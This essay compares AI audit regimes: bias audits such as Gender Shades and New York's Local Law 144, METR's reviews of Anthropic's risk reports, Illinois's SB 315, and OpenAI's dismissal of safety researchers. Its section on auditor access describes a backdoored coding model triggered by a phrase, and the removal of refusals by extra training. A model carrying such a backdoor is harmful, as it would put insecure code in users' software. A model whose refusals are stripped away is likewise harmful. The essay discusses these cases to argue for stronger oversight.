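All five companies could have read the first audit, but the two it did not name still had error rates as high as the other three had at first. This suggests that companies respond more to being named than to a general finding about their industry. Five companies are a small sample, however, and because Raji and Buolamwini reused the original photographs, the companies may have improved most on pictures of that kind. Amazon disputed the result, arguing partly that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face.

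The audit measured accuracy, which was only part of what ethics advocates cared about. Software that recognises everyone equally well may be more useful to a police force that wants to track protesters. Many advocates wanted the police to stop using facial recognition altogether, however accurate it was. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the technology to American police for the time being. The audits had helped build the case against the technology, but the protests probably had more influence on when the companies acted.

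### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made a similar test compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses such a tool.

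The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it. But publishing a ratio that low gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, so the employer has a strong reason not to publish it.

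*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of whether employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students, acting as job seekers, looked for the required documents from 391 employers. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it mainly represents professional jobs. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found, and employers received emails asking whether the search had missed anything.

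Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These counts cannot show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software, but only one needs an audit because the other gives slightly more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have had no such tool, or may have been looking for an auditor. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an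 outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If so, applicants saw mainly the flattering results. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were very small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

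An impact ratio also does not show why a tool prefers one group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* instead changed only the details in job applications that hint at race or sex, such as names, and compared how several language models rated the candidates. It found moderate disparities, which could be attributed to those details because everything else was the same.

Enforcement was also weak. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software has screened them. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit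 of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to a release from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those employers most need investigating. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

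Local Law 144 has a numerical criterion and requires auditors to have no financial stake in the client. Its failures were mostly in scope and consequences. Auditors also had limited access, since most employers lease their hiring software and cannot show them the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings.

### What an auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs, at a minimum, to be able to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. This was enough for Gender Shades. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit. They distinguish three kinds of access:

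- **Black-box access.** The auditor sends queries and reads the answers.
- **White-box access.** The auditor can also examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and can train it further as an experiment.
- **Outside-the-box access.** The auditor sees how the company built the model and uses it, including the training data, the code and the results of internal tests.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure software whenever a request contains a certain phrase. An auditor with black-box access would have to guess the phrase, while one with white-box access could search the model's internal activity for signs of the trigger, though she might still miss it. If she can also train the model further, she can learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge,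 and a little extra training can remove the refusals.

Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. If she learns that a hiring model was trained on one company's past decisions, she can test the model for the prejudices of that company's managers. If she reads the developer's internal results, she can check whether it published only the best ones.

Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak model weights or trade secrets. Casper and his co-authors suggest that auditors sign confidentiality agreements and either work on the company's premises or send their tests through an interface that never releases the weights. These measures would protect secrets, but they would make auditors more dependent on the company's goodwill unless a law guaranteed access.

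The argument for deeper access serves both AI safety and AI ethics advocates. Casper's co-authors included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research. They presented the paper at one of the main AI ethics conferences.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders a good deal of access beyond queries. It publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and the non-profit METR has reviewed several of them. METR is not an independent evaluator in the strict sense, because Anthropic selected it. (METR also had a part in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.)

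METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was little catastrophic risk from models automating AI research. The criticism at least led Anthropic to reconsider how it argued for its models' safety. METR expected the company to revise the public report in response and published an updated review to cover the changes.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with the risk of misalignment and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report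 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. Even so, a reviewer who knows the company can stop publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

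On 15 October, five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reported that six people had nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and tell the public what they concluded.

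METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what such an arrangement can produce. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and performance data for released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

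The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and its unreleased models. News reports focused on the central figure. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before.

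Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models showed that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that it had not, apart from a single jump. This supports Casper and his co-authors' argument for outside-the-box access, since no number of queries to the public models would have revealed the speed-up.

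METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the announcement, though Anthropic also had its own data.

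### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of its research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

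This was useful to the public, but less so than an ordinary scientific paper. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence persuaded it, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An economist who thought METR had underestimated some obstacle to further progress could not test the idea, because Anthropic had redacted the analysis of such obstacles.

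Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this matters in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can learn from it, scientists without a stake in the industry can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. She gave the example of METR's investigation of the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems. METR withheld its prompts and code, but she thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

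Nobody could say that about the November assessment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may still be sound, since many safety advocates would not want to help other developers move faster. An official body could help by reading the full version under a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress obtain it, by subpoena if necessary.

### Illinois's SB 315

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's rules on disclosure and incident reporting largely follow the California and New York laws.

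The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year, the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that companies define this commitment themselves, and that a developer that uses evaluators sparingly can say so.

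The rules for auditors resemble those in finance:

- **Independence.** Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.
- **Competence.** The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards.
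- **Access.** The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary. Wilson Sonsini notes that this includes the unredacted versions of documents the public sees only in part.
- **Publication.** The Act requires developers to publish a report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. They must keep the unredacted version for as long as they deploy the model and five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

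The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Companies do this in finance too, but there a public body supervises the auditors and can punish them. According to DLA Piper, the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers. The risk of losing a licence would give auditors a reason to report problems even when this displeases a client.

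The Act's criterion is a bigger weakness. As under California's law, developers mostly write their own standards, so a company that promised little could pass the audit while a more ambitious one failed. Cooley (2026) describes the Act as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but a process can work as intended and still be inadequate.

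The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 on 27 May, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Democrats hold fewer than 110 seats in the House, so Republicans must have voted for it too. California already imposed most of the bill's disclosure duties on the same companies, which probably made the bill easier to support. The vote is good evidence that compulsory audits appeal to politicians of both parties, but it doesn't show that safety and ethics advocates worked together to get them passed.

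### Could one audit regime serve both groups?

The audits that AI ethics and AI safety advocates have obtained so far have little in common except the word.

| Audit | Criterion | What the auditor sees | Who chooses the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Error rates by sex and skin type | Outputs | The auditors choose the target | Full results |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by race and gender | Data on how the tool scores or selects people | The employer | The ratios, if the employer decides it is covered |
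| METR's November assessment | No pass mark | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic | Conclusions, with much of the evidence redacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act | All reasonably necessary material | The developer | A report, possibly redacted |

The ethics side has better criteria for audits. An impact ratio is crude, but two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. There is no comparable measure of the chance that a company will lose control of a model. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and a model may have learned in training how to do well on the tests. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as METR did in November, and leave formal standards until there is more evidence.

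A single checklist would therefore suit neither group. An auditor who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon may know nothing about employment discrimination. The systems to be audited also differ. A bank's loan software can be biased even if it falls far below the computing threshold in the frontier laws, and an unreleased frontier model might be dangerous before it has made a decision about anyone.

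The rules around an audit are easier to share. Both groups need auditors who do not lose money by reporting bad news, a right of access that a company cannot withdraw, and a public body that reads the unredacted report and can act on it. Both would also gain from a rule that stops developers from deciding for themselves whether they need an audit. One law could set these conditions and let different regulators write the criteria. An employment regulator could specify tests for hiring software, and another body those for frontier models.

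The shared rules would cover procedure, but the two groups would still disagree about which criteria to write first and how much to spend on each. An ethics advocate might reasonably object to paying for a new auditing profession if its first job, as in Illinois, was to check compliance with a law about catastrophes.

### Do weak audits lend companies false credit?

An audit can make things worse if people trust it more than it deserves. Under Local Law 144, an employer can truthfully tell applicants that an independent auditor has tested its software for bias, even if the auditor found a low impact ratio. The law also does not require auditors to test for discrimination by age or disability. A frontier developer that passes an Illinois audit will be able to say that an outsider has checked its safety practices, even if those practices are minimal.

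Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and concludes that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

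METR needs access to developers' models for its research, and developers provide it for free. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's data for its work only partly meets that standard.

An evaluator can depend on a company and still report unwelcome findings, especially if it states its conflicts of interest and says where the company has cut its report. The best evidence comes from METR, whose reviewers publicly reported that Anthropic's case against misalignment was far from adequate, that the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence implied, and that it might already have crossed a warning threshold.

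One argument for starting with imperfect audits is that auditors need practice. The researchers who studied Local Law 144 criticised it severely, but they credited it with creating a market for auditors and making some information public for the first time. But New York's experience suggests that improvement is slow. The law had been in effect for almost two and a half years when the comptroller found that enforcement did not work. During that time, employers with good results could advertise them while others stayed silent.

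Cotra's proposal to publish the evidence answers the objection better than a promise of improvement does, because it lets outsiders find out which audits are weak. An auditor's praise for a company should count for less when nobody else can see the evidence for it. Raji and Buolamwini were able to repeat the method of Gender Shades, but outsiders cannot check an audit that an employer has paid for and hidden, and they can only partly check an assessment whose best evidence the company has redacted.

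## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator. He says the only reason he was told was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from a company's staff. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for instance, relied partly on interviews with employees. If employees fear losing their jobs for saying too much, evaluators will learn less, whatever access the company has promised them.

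### The researchers and their work

All three researchers belong to the AI safety camp. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Balesni was a founding member of the safety group Apollo Research. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and then helped run OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined "pacing", the term more than a thousand AI company employees used when they called for a slowdown in July 2026.

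Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. The company let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine internal records of the attack.

On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody could enforce it in court.

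### The first reports and the letter

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Early reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

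A week later, on 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee that the company set up in 2024. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described the dismissal on social media. The table gives only their version of events.

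| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
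| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. |

Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts fit that warning better than her own, because the reason she reports for her dismissal had nothing to do with outside groups. She may believe that the email was a pretext, though.

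The three also responded to rumours inside the company. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, had published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and his co-authors said they were not its source and argued that they had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to models that people cannot monitor. They had also heard of an allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never put to them.

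The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, but it did not say which policies or what information.

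OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to *Fortune*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that it said a research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers went public. In it, the leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

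### The dispute about METR

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for working with outside researchers, but it has not said publicly whether Korbak's messages to METR were among the violations. It did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to *Fortune*. It told NPR that the mishandling, in NPR's paraphrase, "went beyond" work with an evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the case. METR declined to comment.

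Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) gave a different account of the outside contact, reporting that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, named the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with him used disappearing messages. The three maintain that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

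The disappearing messages prove little, because many people who discuss security turn the feature on by habit, and someone leaking secrets might do the same. If the messages are gone, they can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers. Greenblatt's employer had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, so some contact with him might have been ordinary work. Model designs are less obviously relevant to a break-in, but they are relevant to Balesni's other project, an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable. Balesni says that board members and senior executives knew about this project and that he checked with his managers throughout.

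The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say that nobody had run such an investigation before and that the company was working out its policies as it went. Balesni acknowledges sharing material after removing sensitive details, so he and the company may simply have disagreed about what could be shared. If OpenAI had a written policy in September that forbade what he did, it could publish that policy to show that the rule existed, without revealing any secrets.

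According to the Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Concern about leaks after the arrest may explain why the company reacted so strongly, but the arrest is not evidence about the three researchers.

Without the investigation's findings, the messages or the policies, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished the three researchers for cooperating with evaluators, enforced a reasonable rule, or did some of each. OpenAI may also have had different reasons for each dismissal.

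### Whistleblower law

The researchers probably had no legal protection for talking to METR or Greenblatt. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who explained that the law protects Californian whistleblowers when they report to the government, to the police or within their company. He knew of no law that covers disclosures to a private safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and he reserved judgement until more was known.

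All three researchers might count as "covered employees" under California's SB 53, since they worked on dangers from very capable models. If Korbak had concluded that a new kind of model could escape human control and kill hundreds of people, the law could have protected him for telling his managers or the state's Attorney General. It would not have protected him for telling METR, whose staff could probably judge the warning better than most officials. The pending federal bill also leaves out private evaluators, so neither measure provides the channel to an independent organisation that the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted.

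Bullock's doubts are reasonable, because a right to share information with any private group would be hard to limit. An employee could call almost anyone a safety expert, and a nonprofit has no general duty to keep a company's secrets. Legislators could instead protect good-faith disclosures to evaluators whom the company has invited in and bound to confidentiality. That would cover conversations like Korbak's with METR, if they stayed within the evaluation, but not private conversations with an outside expert.

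The researchers might also have a claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. If one of them had warned a manager of a catastrophic danger, and the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove under SB 53 that it would have dismissed that person anyway. But none of them has publicly described such a warning, and Balesni wrote that he understood that senior people supported his work.

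The letter cites no whistleblower law, and Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns. No lawsuit or retaliation complaint from any of them had become public by early December, though a confidential complaint or private settlement could exist.

### Official inquiries and company policy

Two government inquiries into OpenAI became public at about the same time as the dismissals, but neither was about them. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had issued a subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission was examining safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

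On 29 October, Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat from Texas, and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with questions about the dismissals. On 10 August, Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. Three weeks later, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that neither company had disclosed enough.

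They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November.

Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to Casar in August had not mentioned this. The two employees have a stronger claim to whistleblower protection than Korbak and his colleagues because they raised their concerns inside the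 company, but they would still have needed to report a breach of law or a catastrophic danger.

No public reply from OpenAI to the October letter had surfaced by early December. The company could decline to answer because the letter came from members of Congress and was not a subpoena. The signatories were all Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House.

When OpenAI defended the firings, it did not announce a change in its whistleblower policy, but it said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators. On the day of the Democrats' letter, it reported that its new monitoring system had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead when run on records of the breach. That is useful, but it does not meet the researchers' request for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An employee with a question for METR needs to know whom to ask for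 permission, what to leave out and which messaging service to use.

### Who defended the three

Progressive politicians and campaigners reacted first. Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" soon after the news broke and wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's talk of slowing AI development with the removal of people hired to keep the public safe. These reactions came before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about what the researchers had done, so they reflect distrust of the company more than the merits of the case.

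People who help whistleblowers made a more detailed defence on 12 October. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers two days after signing the White House accord. They argued that under voluntary self-policing a company shares only what it wants to. They also argued against taking OpenAI's word, because it had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and had kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

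OpenAI's record is a good reason to want independent confirmation of its claims. But a company that is slow to disclose hacks can still be right that an employee broke its rules, and Koch and his co-authors had no inside evidence about whether that happened.

The safety groups closest to the dispute were more cautious. METR did not comment on the firings, and Bullock, who works on AI law, withheld judgement. METR had good reasons for silence, since it might have held relevant confidential information and needed OpenAI's permission to continue its work. NPR reported that many people in AI safety called for evaluators to have more access to companies, which supports what the three researchers were asking for but not necessarily the researchers themselves.

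Public support from well-known AI ethics advocates is hard to find. Casar and the campaigners share some of the ethics camp's concerns, such as the power of large companies over workers, but they are not AI ethics researchers, so their support does not count as support from people like Timnit Gebru or Margaret Mitchell. Both women had lost jobs at Google in disputes over their research and might have sympathised. Either may have said so in a post or private message that reporters missed.

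### The January dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a safety executive who had raised concerns about child safety. The *Wall Street Journal* identified the product she had objected to as an "adult mode". OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied.

In both cases, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety, the employees rejected it, and the public saw no independent finding. The timing was suspicious both times, but an employee who objects to a product may also have committed misconduct.

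The executive's concern, harm to children from a forthcoming product, was closer to those of AI ethics advocates. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely count as a catastrophe under SB 53, so she would probably have needed to show that she was reporting a violation of law. Korbak and his colleagues worked on dangers that SB 53 does recognise, but the contacts OpenAI reportedly objected to were with people outside the law's protected channels.

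Karl Koch defended both the executive and the three researchers. In August, Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, used the executive's case to argue for a stronger federal law. They argued that almost nobody could prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company would learn from what happened to her, though they did not claim to know that OpenAI had retaliated. Koch's October article made much the same argument in defense of the three researchers.

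This is real support for people with different concerns, but it comes from someone whose work is protecting whistleblowers, and he would presumably also have defended someone who reported biased hiring. It does not show that safety advocates will defend ethics advocates, or the reverse. There is no clear example of a major AI safety organisation publicly defending the January executive, or of a prominent ethics advocate defending the October researchers.

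The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the two groups abandoned each other. The January case centered on an allegation of discrimination that outsiders could not assess and that ethics advocates especially would hesitate to reject. In October, OpenAI's secrecy gave cautious people a reason to wait. People can also help a dismissed colleague privately, by finding her a lawyer or a job. The House Democrats' question about other dismissals was broad enough to include the January executive, so a full answer from OpenAI would have put both cases before the same members of Congress.

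## Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Writing a paper together is an easier form of cooperation than publicly defending a dismissed colleague, and conference proceedings record who has done it. Two studies have used such records to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. A December 2025 study mapped who writes with whom, and a March 2026 study compared what the two fields write about. Researchers seem to write mostly with others in their own field, even though the two fields' subjects are becoming more similar.

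### How Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance".

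In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. They therefore had a language model read each remaining title and abstract and reject papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90 percent of them.

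Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from the safety and ethics lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0 and "mixed" if it scored anything in between. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

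They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had written together.

### The 83 percent figure

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of links that join two members of the same group, which was 83.1 percent. Out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the groups. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were to another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total.

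If researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field, roughly half the links would still fall within a group. Roytburg and Miller tested in two ways whether chance could explain their result. In one test, they kept the links but shuffled the field labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed the partners at random. They repeated each test 1,000 times, and the randomized networks were very rarely as divided as the real one.

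They also counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links. The share was 16.9 percent for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. For pairs of ethics researchers, it was only 15.0 percent. By that measure, ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers, so ethics research seems to consist of many small circles. This does not fit well with the picture of two closed camps.

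### A network with one bridge

Suppose Amir, Beth and Carl work on safety, and each has written with the other two. Dina, Emil and Fay have done the same in ethics. Gita works on both subjects and has written one paper with Carl and another with Dina.

Six of the eight links in this network, or 75 percent, are within a group. All nine possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are connected through Gita. Amir, for example, reaches Fay through Carl, Gita and Dina. If Gita stops publishing, none of the nine pairs is connected. A single paper by Beth and Emil would keep the groups connected without Gita.

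Roytburg and Miller found a less extreme version of this. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, and the top 5 percent lay on 88.1 percent. In their summary, they write that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the links between the groups, but in the detailed results they count authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1 to 85.8 percent, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7 percent.

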